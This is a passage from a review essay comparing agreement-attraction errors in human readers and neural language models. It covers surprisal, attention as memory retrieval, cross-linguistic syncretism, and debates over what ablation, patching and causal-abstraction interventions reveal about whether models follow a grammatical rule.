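The dispute is unresolved. An earlier reading study found that plural attractors also slow readers down in correct sentences. Wagers and colleagues think this is because plural nouns take longer to read, since the slowdown in their data begins before the verb. Their theory also applies mainly to readers, because a speaker who hasn't yet chosen a verb can't use its number as a search cue. Neither can a language model, which has to assign probabilities to *is* and *are* before either word appears.

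### Surprisal as a measure of reading difficulty

To compare models with readers, researchers use surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) defines it as

$$S(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{the words before it})$$

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. The hypothesis is that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses a common method to test this. It estimates the relationship on ordinary sentences, allowing for factors such as word length and frequency, and then uses that estimate to predict reading times for difficult sentences.

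Reading times predicted from surprisal are often too low for garden-path sentences, which first lead the reader to a wrong analysis. Studies of attraction therefore tend to focus more on whether a model's surprisal changes in the right direction than on the exact number of milliseconds.

### Recurrent networks err in different places

*Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (Linzen and Leonard, 2018) gave people and LSTMs the same task. The 384 participants read sentence beginnings like "The demo tape from the popular rock singers" and chose between *is* and *are*. The networks, 20 with 50 units and 20 with 1,000, had learned from Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural.

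People and the networks both made more errors when the subject and the attractor differed in number, and more with singular subjects than with plural ones. But when the attractor was in a relative clause ("The demo tape that promoted the rock singers"), people made slightly fewer errors, while the networks made many more. In the hardest condition, the larger networks were wrong 24% of the time and the smaller ones 30%.

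Next, Linzen and Leonard used sentences with two possible attractors, like "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". In people, *worms* caused nearly all the errors, and making *trees* plural as well had no significant effect. In the networks, the effects of the two attractors added up, although *trees* alone caused very few errors despite being next to the verb. When they reversed the order ("The bird near the trees that eats the worms"), the networks' error rate more than doubled.

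They suspected that training had biased the networks toward short relative clauses. If so, a network might treat the clause as finished by the time it reaches *trees*, but as still open right after *worms*. They tested this with "The lion that the tigers" and "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers", where the next verb should agree with *tigers*. The longer the clause, the more often the networks agreed with *lion* instead, even though *tigers* was always the last word. So the networks do keep track of clauses, as a grammatical rule would require, but they partly use length as a cue for where a clause ends.

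These networks were trained specifically on agreement. In *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, Arehalli and Linzen (2020) instead used LSTMs trained only to predict words to simulate six experiments on agreement attraction in people. The models reproduced the main human result in three.

### Attention as a search of memory

An attention head in a transformer compares a query from the current word with a key from each earlier word, much as cue-based retrieval compares a verb's cues with the features of nouns in memory. Ryu and Lewis (2021) develop this parallel with GPT-2 in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*. A verb that disagreed with its subject had lower surprisal when another noun matched the verb in number, consistent with people's faster reading times in such sentences. The attention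 patterns of some subject-tracking heads also fitted the theory.

If each attention head counts as a memory search, the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, searches memory 144 times at every word. Theories of human memory allow only one or two searches. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) therefore built a recurrent network with a single attention head and trained 15 versions of it on about 103 million words from Wikipedia.

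They tested it with attractors that match the verb in number or in meaning. An example of the latter is "The drawer with the knife really cuts", which people find more plausible than "The drawer with the handle really cuts", because knives cut things. The measure was the subject's share of the attention that the verb pays to the two nouns:

$$\text{share} = \frac{A_{\text{subject}}}{A_{\text{subject}} + A_{\text{other noun}}}$$

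The subject's share of the network's attention fell when an attractor matched the verb in number or in meaning. When an attractor matched in both, the two effects added up, as they do in people. But with no matching attractor, the subject's share was only 53% to 56%, while people correctly rejected the corresponding sentences 75% to 90% of the time. Timkey and Linzen found that the network often spread its attention over many words.

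In the same test on GPT-2, one head responded to attractors that matched in number but not to those that matched in meaning, and another head did the reverse. If both heads help identify the subject, GPT-2 combines several partly independent signals, as the cue hypothesis proposes. But these are observations of attention, and nobody switched off either head in this experiment to see whether the attractor then lost its influence.

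Another problem is that these studies measure attention from the verb, after a left-to-right model has already assigned the verb its probability. Attention from *are* may be a reasonable model of what a reader does on seeing *are*, but it can't explain why the model gave *are* a higher or lower probability.

### Eleven transformers

*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, by von der Malsburg and Padó, tests whether transformers show the whole human pattern, including the cases where people show no attraction. They tested eleven models from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma 3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters, on sentences based on those of Wagers and colleagues. One set had prepositional phrases, like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", and the other had object relatives, like "The marines who the officer want to promote", where *officer*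 is the subject of *want*.

The table shows how much the verb's surprisal changes, in bits, when the other noun differs from the subject in number instead of matching it. The values come from regressions over all eleven models.

| Subject | Verb | Effect in people | Prepositional phrase | Object relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | right | none | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Singular | wrong | faster reading | −2.4 | −0.9 |
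| Plural | right | none | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Plural | wrong | none | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The models match people well on sentences with prepositional phrases. In all eleven models, a plural attractor lowers the surprisal of a wrong plural verb, by 2.4 bits, which makes the verb about five times as probable. Nine models also show a smaller effect for wrong singular verbs after plural subjects, where von der Malsburg and Padó expected none. This may not be a real mismatch with people, because the prepositional-phrase experiments of Wagers and colleagues had only singular subjects, and the people Linzen and Leonard tested did make some attraction errors with plural subjects.

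The grammaticality asymmetry is less impressive than it looks, because in a model it follows almost automatically from the fact that surprisal is logarithmic. After "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly", the right verb has an average surprisal of 5.5 bits, or a probability of about 2.2%, and the wrong verb has 12.7 bits, or about 0.015%. A plural attractor raises the wrong verb's probability to about 0.076%. Even if all of this increase came from the right verb, the right verb's probability would fall only to about 2.1%, and its surprisal would rise by just 0.04 bits.

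The models' asymmetry is not evidence that they retrieve nouns the way Wagers and colleagues think people do. A model that gave a plural reading of the subject a weight of only 3% would produce the same numbers. The argument against faulty encoding in people assumes that a reader stores the subject as either singular or plural each time, but a model's probabilities can reflect a mixture of the two.

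With object relatives, none of the eleven models reproduces the whole human pattern. Most models outside the XGLM family still assign lower surprisal to the wrong verb when the subject is singular and the other noun plural, but they also predict effects that people don't show. Nearly all of the eleven assign *lower* surprisal to the right verb in "The marine who the officers want" than in "The marines who the officers want", whereas interference from the other noun should make it higher in the first sentence. Von der Malsburg and Padó call these results chaotic and conclude that current transformers don't explain how people process such sentences.

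The failure matters less for the question of how models compute agreement, because the surprisal of one verb form reflects everything that makes the verb predictable. After *officers*, a singular *marine* lowers the surprisal of both *want* and *wants*, so it seems to make the verb itself easier to predict. Comparing the two forms after the same beginning removes this effect. The table gives the ratios implied by the regressions.

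| Beginning | Right form is more probable by a factor of |
|---|---|
| The marine who the officer … | 13 |
| The marines who the officer … | 6 |
| The marines who the officers … | 156 |
| The marine who the officers … | 187 |

On this measure, the other noun interferes when the subject is singular but has no significant effect when the subject is plural. On average, then, the models do show the human asymmetry, though they differ widely from one another. This still doesn't show that surprisal explains reading times, because the measure compares two verb forms and readers see only one.

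Von der Malsburg and Padó consider several explanations for the difference between the constructions. One is that the prepositional phrases preceded *was* or *were*, which are easier to predict than verbs like *want*. Another is that models trained on several languages may behave less like English readers, although the results for prepositional phrases showed no sign of this.

### Nouns that look like subjects

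Some word forms can fill more than one grammatical role, which linguists call syncretism. English *gardens* has the same form as a subject or an object, while *elves'* can only be a possessor. Cue-based retrieval predicts that an attractor interferes more with agreement if its form could also be a subject's. Results from people match this prediction in English, German and Russian, but not in Turkish, where the ambiguous word is the subject noun.

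*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) tested GPT-2-style models in all four languages. The table shows how much, in bits, a plural attractor changes the surprisal of a wrong plural verb.

| Language | Ambiguous form | Unambiguous form | Does ambiguity increase errors in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | yes |
| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | yes |
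| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | yes |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | no |

Turk and Neu report that models match people in English and Turkish, and partly in Russian. The Turkish result is weak evidence because the standard errors are larger than the effects. The German model shows attraction, but ambiguity has almost no effect on it.

Even the English result has another possible explanation. The ambiguous comparison changes "the elves' garden" to "the elves' gardens", which puts a plural noun right before the verb. The unambiguous one changes "the elf's gardens" to "the elves' gardens", so the noun right before the verb is plural in both versions. A model that gives extra weight to the most recent noun would also show a larger effect in the ambiguous comparison.

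The model's most interesting failure to match people is in Russian, where *večerinki* can mean "of the party" or, as a subject, "parties". Even after a preposition that requires the first meaning, people make more agreement errors with this singular form than with the true plural, *večerinok*. The model shows hardly any such reversal. Turk and Neu suggest that it relies more than people do on the surrounding syntax to identify the form. If so, its attraction errors depend more on the noun's actual number than on its spelling.

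### Where the error could arise

Very few experiments have intervened on attraction. In LSTMs, the short-range units are an obvious possible cause, and Lu and colleagues reduced errors by blocking the main path through which the attractor influences the verb. Ravfogel and colleagues corrected some errors in BERT by editing its representations of clauses, and Kumon and Yanaka corrected some in Pythia-1B by amplifying attention heads.

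The circuit studies in transformers varied only the subject's number, so they are little help in explaining agreement attraction. The neurons in Pythia-1B that favour the wrong verb might contribute to it, but nobody has shown that they respond to attractors.

In a left-to-right transformer, positions can attend only to themselves and earlier positions. In "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly", the vector at *slogan* therefore can't contain anything about *posters*, so attraction can't come from faulty encoding at the subject noun. The plural must reach the position before the verb through attention, either directly or through a word in between. In "The marines who the officer", the plural noun comes before the subject *officer*, so *marines* could already have altered the vector at *officer*.

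An experimenter could distinguish these routes by patching the attractor's number at one position at a time. If patching the vector at *officer* removed the effect of *marines*, that would suggest something like a distorted representation of the subject. If only patching the output of a later attention head had this effect, the error would look more like retrieving the wrong noun.

An error could also come from an incomplete rule. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a small transformer must work out which noun plays which role in a sentence. A hand-written program that matches patterns around the verb makes attraction-like errors unless it has a specific instruction to skip nouns in prepositional phrases. The paper hypothesizes that the trained transformer never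 learned to skip them. It didn't test number agreement, but the program shows that attraction-like errors can occur without a vote among nouns.

Michaelov and Arnett found that attraction emerged in the Pythia models during training, when the models began to rely on the preceding word. They suggest that this short-range prediction partly explains grammatical behaviour. Attraction in a fully trained model could be left over from that stage. But relying on the preceding word alone can't explain the 2.4-bit effect, because an adverb separated the attractor from the verb in the sentences where it was measured.

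### Errors in the training text

A simpler explanation is that models make attraction errors because people make them in writing. Wagers and colleagues found such errors even in carefully edited texts, including "the problems that incrementality pose" from a 2007 work. A model that learns to predict human writing should give these wrong verb forms some probability, whatever mechanism it uses. Von der Malsburg and Padó raise this possibility and leave it to future work.

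The size of the effect is compatible with models learning these errors from human writing. In the prepositional-phrase sentences, the right verb is on average about 150 times as probable as the wrong one after a singular attractor, and about 31 times as probable after a plural one. The second ratio corresponds to roughly 3% wrong verbs. Speakers in experiments make errors up to 13% of the time, so 3% is not an implausible rate for a mixture of edited and unedited writing.

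But copying errors from the training data can't fully explain attraction errors in every network. Linzen and Leonard trained LSTMs on data from which they had removed all sentences whose verb didn't agree with its subject. The LSTMs still made attraction errors, more often with singular subjects than with plural ones. Linzen and Leonard suggest that this asymmetry may arise because singular nouns are more common.

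The same filtering would be a good test for transformers. Wei and colleagues have trained BERT models on Wikipedia text with selected sentences removed, so the method is practical. If a left-to-right transformer trained on text without agreement errors still gave *were* a higher probability after "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly", the attraction would have to come from how the model processes the sentence.

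## Disputes over what the interventions establish

Most claims about an agreement mechanism rest on an intervention that changed the verb. Critics question whether such a change shows how a network works without intervention. Researchers also disagree about whether to call what they have found a rule.

### Unusual states and hidden backups

Ablation can put a network into a state that it never enters on its own, so the errors may come from the disturbance rather than from the loss of a particular function. In the English LSTM, unit 988 is normally near zero when the subject is plural, and the plural unit, 776, is nearly inactive when the subject is singular. Setting unit 988 to zero after a singular subject therefore leaves neither long-range unit encoding the subject's number just before the verb, which should rarely happen in the intact network.

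The usual reply is that a general disturbance should affect singular and plural subjects alike, whereas removing unit 776 affected only plural ones. This reply is weaker for the syntax units. Removing them did more harm than removing random groups of the same size, but removing any group of unusually active units might do that, whatever the units encode. The replacement value also matters. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, the difference in harm between selected and random units shrank considerably when activations were replaced with averages instead of zeros.

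Backup components cause the opposite mistake by making an important part look unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a study by McGrath and colleagues that found such backups in large language models. Pythia-1B may have them too. When Yao and colleagues ablated everything in the layers and positions they were considering, the agreement gap was still 0.58, so the right verb remained about 1.8 times as probable as the wrong one. Other routes must supply this remainder, but it's unclear whether they contribute as much in the intact model. One could test whether the secondary head, L15 H2, acts as a backup by measuring whether it adds more to the right verb's score after the main circuit is ablated.

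### An edit that works through a dormant pathway

The main argument of Makelov and colleagues is about edits to a single direction. Such an edit can produce exactly the expected output even if the model never uses that direction for the task. Their example is a network small enough to check by hand. It copies a number $x$ to two of its three hidden units and outputs a weighted sum:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x) \qquad\qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

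To turn this into an agreement network, let $x$ be +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and let a positive output favour *is*. The subject's number reaches the output only through $h_3$. Unit $h_1$ also holds the number but is disconnected from the output, while $h_2$ is connected to it but is always zero.

Now take the singular sentence and swap in the plural sentence's value along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$:

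$$h' = (1,0,1) + \frac{-1-1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,-1,1)$$

The output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, so the network now favours *are*, even though $h_3$, the unit that carries grammatical number, still holds +1. The edit used the difference between the sentences in the disconnected unit to change the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. They applied distributed alignment search to a feed-forward network that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. In the table, 100% means the swap removed the whole gap between the two names' scores.

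| What they swapped | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward network, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction inside it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the vector leaving layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping all the activations in the feed-forward network did not reduce the gap, but swapping only one direction within them removed nearly half of it. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the network's output eliminated most of this effect. Many directions have no effect on the output because the network maps 3,072 neurons to 768 output values. The direction in the vector leaving the layer kept much more of its effect.

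In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that even $h_3$, the good direction in the toy network, fails the test in the table because its connected part keeps only 20% of the effect.

Their arithmetic is right, but the same calculation gives 40% for the bad direction, so it ranks the two in the wrong order. If we first rescale the connected part to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, both directions keep their full effect, although according to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make $h_3$ look worse. The test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy network because the network has a single output, so every direction's connected part lies along the same line. The test is more informative for GPT-2's feed-forward network, which has 768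 outputs.

Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They note that if one name has a probability of 0.505 and the other 0.495, lowering the first to 0.5025 halves the gap but changes nothing of interest. But the gaps in GPT-2 were much larger. The right name was typically about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, and removing 46.7% of that gap leaves it about 6 times as probable.

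The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got about 4% in the feed-forward network and 70% in the vector leaving the layer. The groups disagree about whether a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use is a discovery about the model or an artefact of the edit. For subject-verb agreement, I think the objection that it is an artefact stands, because the question is how a model picks the verb when nobody intervenes.

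Most of the agreement edits, however, are less exposed to this problem than the feed-forward example is. The BERT studies and *CausalGym* edited the vectors that pass between layers, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer such problems. *CausalGym* also learned its directions from many examples and tested them on others, as demanded in the reply.

The check described earlier for the single direction in head L13 H7 of Pythia-1B keeps the model's own value along that direction and averages out the rest. Passing it is only limited reassurance, because the bad toy direction passes too. Keeping only the toy direction's value leaves $h = (x/2,\,x/2,\,0)$, and the output is still $x$. It is more reassuring that swapping the whole head has about the same effect as swapping the direction, whereas swapping GPT-2's whole feed-forward network had no effect. The head's 256 values also feed into a vector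 of 2,048, so none of its directions has to be disconnected.

The clause edits in BERT have a different defence. An edit can flip a verb's number just by activating something that favours *are*. But Ravfogel and colleagues' edit changed the verb only when the two nouns differed in number, so a dormant pathway behind it would have to select one of the nouns. It's hard to see why BERT would have learned such a pathway without using it.

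### Matching any algorithm to any network

All of these swaps assume that a model encodes number along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if researchers drop this assumption. They work with causal abstraction, in which an algorithm counts as a description of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. An invertible map $\phi$ says which part corresponds to which variable:

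$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h))\big)$$

The experimenter uses a function $\phi$ to translate the activity $h$ into variables, replaces one variable with its value from another sentence, and translates back. In distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is a rotation, so each variable is the value along some set of directions. Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, any network can be matched to any algorithm that gives the same answers, under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activity.

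If the activity before the verb differs for every sentence, a powerful enough map $\phi$ can compute the subject's number itself and store it as a variable. Its inverse can then turn a changed variable into activity that makes the network output the other verb. The intervention can therefore succeed even if the network has no variable for the subject's number. A different map could match the same network to an algorithm that chooses the verb by a vote among the nouns, provided that the vote gives the same verbs.

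They also showed this in experiments on the John-and-Mary task, where nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match.

Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps avoids the problem, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. This assumption is doubtful in BERT, where nonlinear edits and probes sometimes worked better than linear ones. A linear search may therefore miss part of the mechanism, but a very flexible search may find one that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these risks.

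A practical safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, as *CausalGym* does. Ablating a particular neuron or swapping a particular head involves no learned map, so this objection doesn't apply to the LSTM's number units or the 18 neurons in Pythia-1B, though other doubts about them may remain.

### Different searches, different circuits

Which neurons and heads a study identifies depends on how it searches for them. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which changing the contrasting sentences produced a different circuit for the same task. It proposes a search that uses paraphrases instead of contrasting sentences.

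For each of 100 sentences, they calculate how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its error, and average the result over five paraphrases. Within each layer, they then find the few directions that account for 95% of these gradients, treating attention and feed-forward weights separately. The importance of a head $u$ is a product:

$$I(u) = \text{consistency of its layer} \times \text{share of } u$$

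Consistency is high when the gradients from different sentences point the same way. The share measures how much the head contributes to the directions those gradients have in common. Many of the agreement paraphrases put another noun before the subject, as in "The novel records that the song the ministers admire", so this search should depend less than most earlier ones on the subject being the first noun.

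Zhang and colleagues compared their ranking with three based on patching. They replaced the activity of the top-ranked heads with activity from a contrasting sentence and measured how much of the effect of replacing every head was missing. A score of 1 means the replacement had no effect, and 0 means it had the full effect.

Zhang and colleagues used three agreement tests in GPT-2 Small. On sentences from Marvin and Linzen's templates, and on simple ones like "The author" and "The authors", the score levelled off at about 0.25 to 0.35 for all four methods of ranking heads. Zhang and colleagues attribute this remainder to feed-forward networks. But by their definition, the score has to reach 0 once every head has been replaced, whatever the feed-forward networks do, so the remainder must come from heads that all four methods rank low.

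On the remaining test, with sentences like "These students who loved the Borgias", the new ranking did better than the others for the first ten heads. In Pythia-160M it did worse, taking about 40 heads to reach 0, compared with about 10 for the patching methods.

Methods with similar curves may have picked different heads. The methods' choices can be checked on the John-and-Mary task, for which earlier work listed 26 heads, but there is no such list for agreement. The top ten heads from the new method and from one of the patching methods were all on the John-and-Mary list, but the patching method found more of the remaining listed heads just below its top ten.

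A common reply is that the search only proposes candidates, and intervening on them shows which ones matter. Yao and colleagues, for example, select neurons with RelP and then test them. Testing protects against including irrelevant parts, but if a model has several routes to agreement, two quite different circuits can both pass the test. Each would then be a real route but not the whole mechanism.

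Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agreement components serve other tasks. They restricted GPT-2's activity to the directions associated with two components that their method had classed as specialised for agreement. This raised the right answer's score by 0.53 to 0.80 on the agreement tests, but by 2.20 on a test of whether *he* or *she* follows unfinished sentences like "The photographer wished that". They suggest that the model reuses agreement components to link pronouns to nouns. Restricting Pythia-160M's activity to the corresponding directions lowered the score on the pronoun test by 1.64, so the reuse may be specific to GPT-2.

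### Syntax, heuristics or a mixture

Suppose that the main interventions are sound. Researchers still describe the result in different ways.

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that LSTMs implement "genuinely syntactic processing mechanisms", though only "to some extent". They base this mainly on the behaviour of unit 1150 and its strong connections to the number units, from which they infer that superficial heuristics can't explain everything the network does. They also conclude that raw text and a general-purpose memory may be enough for learning non-trivial grammatical rules.

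Others think that heuristics explain much of the models' success at agreement. Kuncoro and colleagues pointed to the first noun's grammatical number as a cue, and Linzen and Leonard showed that their networks partly used a clause's length to guess where it ended. On this view, a network can seem to use syntax because, in most test sentences, such cues lead to the same verb form as the sentence's structure.

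One result from the 2019 ablation study gives the sceptics some support. The intact LSTM was right 92.0% of the time on sentences like "The boys near the car greet", but only 68.9% of the time when a name replaced the second noun, as in "The boys near Pat greet". Both sentences have the same structure, so a mechanism that used only structure should be about equally accurate on both. Names may cause errors because they are so often subjects themselves. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on the sentences with names to 39.9%, so this long-range unit was helping even there. Lakretz and colleagues can therefore argue that the structure-guided part works and that something else in the network overrides it.

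Linzen and Baroni already describe this LSTM as a mix of a syntax-based rule and cells that rely on linear distance. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, go further and treat language models as working examples of gradient grammar, in which knowledge of language comes in degrees and develops through use. If they are right, a mechanism that usually follows the subject but also responds to word frequency isn't a defective rule, because grammatical knowledge may work that way in general.

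The gradient view fits the frequency effects in BERT particularly well, but its weakness is that it can fit almost any result. A vote among nouns would also produce graded results, as would a rule that sometimes finds the wrong noun. To compete with either hypothesis, a gradient account has to specify which influences combine and how strongly, and predict what happens when an experimenter removes one of them.

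### One cause for every judgement

Philosophers have a stricter standard for knowing a rule. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language whose ten names and ten predicates combine into 100 sentences. Two speakers may understand all 100, though one learned each sentence separately and the other learned the 20 words. The second speaker has a single state that helps explain their understanding of all ten sentences containing a given name, and losing that state would affect all ten. Martin Davies developed this idea into the demand for a causal common factor, mentioned in the first section. For agreement, this means one state must help cause the right verb in every construction the rule covers.

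Pythia-1B seems to have such a state. The direction in L13 H7 carries number to the verb in several constructions. But this isn't enough for the rule that a verb agrees with its subject. Write the model's choice of verb for a sentence $s$ as

$$\text{verb}(s) = R\big(\text{number of } N(s)\big)$$

where $N$ selects a noun and $R$ turns its number into a verb form. The shared channel belongs to $R$. Now replace $N$ with a function that always selects the latest noun. The same channel would still be a common cause of every verb the model produces, but the model would be following a different rule. The channel therefore explains why the verb matches the selected noun, not why the selected noun is the subject.

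The evidence about the channel is consistent with the model selecting the first noun in one construction and the noun after *that* in another. An experimenter would have to intervene on the selection to find out whether it does.

| Intervention | One shared selector | A separate selector for each construction |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the number channel | agreement fails everywhere | agreement fails everywhere |
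| Reverse the number in the channel | the verb flips everywhere | the verb flips everywhere |
| Damage the selector for relative clauses | errors in every construction with two nouns | errors only with relative clauses |

Most of the transformer circuit studies intervened on number, as in the first two rows of the table, where the predictions are the same. Ravfogel and colleagues' edits in BERT are closer to the intervention in the last row. The edits transferred only partly between types of relative clause, which is some evidence against a fully shared selector.

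The best answer to this argument is that the attention head L13 H7 applies the same learned weights in every sentence when it compares its query with the key of each earlier word. If this comparison picks out the subject in every construction, the model must mark subjects in a form that those weights can detect. The head would then be a common cause of the selection as well as the transport.

One can object that different shortcuts might produce this mark in different constructions, so the same problem arises for how the model recognises subjects. But a model could have one agreement rule and several ways of recognising subjects. Evans's second speaker may likewise recognise a name by sound in speech and by shape in print, and we wouldn't conclude that the speaker has two pieces of knowledge about what the name means.

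I find this convincing as a point about rules, but nobody has shown that Pythia-1B works this way. L13 H7 also takes number information from the preposition, so earlier layers may already have determined which noun the verb agrees with. When an adverb comes before the verb, other components account for much of the agreement, so even the shared channel doesn't cover every case.

The answer also needs the mark to mean more than "the noun the model selected". If the mark were just the sum of a few shortcuts that agree on the test sentences, calling it a subject mark would only rename the cue hypothesis as the rule hypothesis. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with a transfer test. They would find the mark on *guard* in "The guard near the doctors", add it to *doctors* in "The guard that the doctors liked", and check whether the head now copies its number from *doctors*. The mark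 should also appear on subjects in constructions where the usual shortcuts fail, such as *officer* in "The bankers knew the officer".
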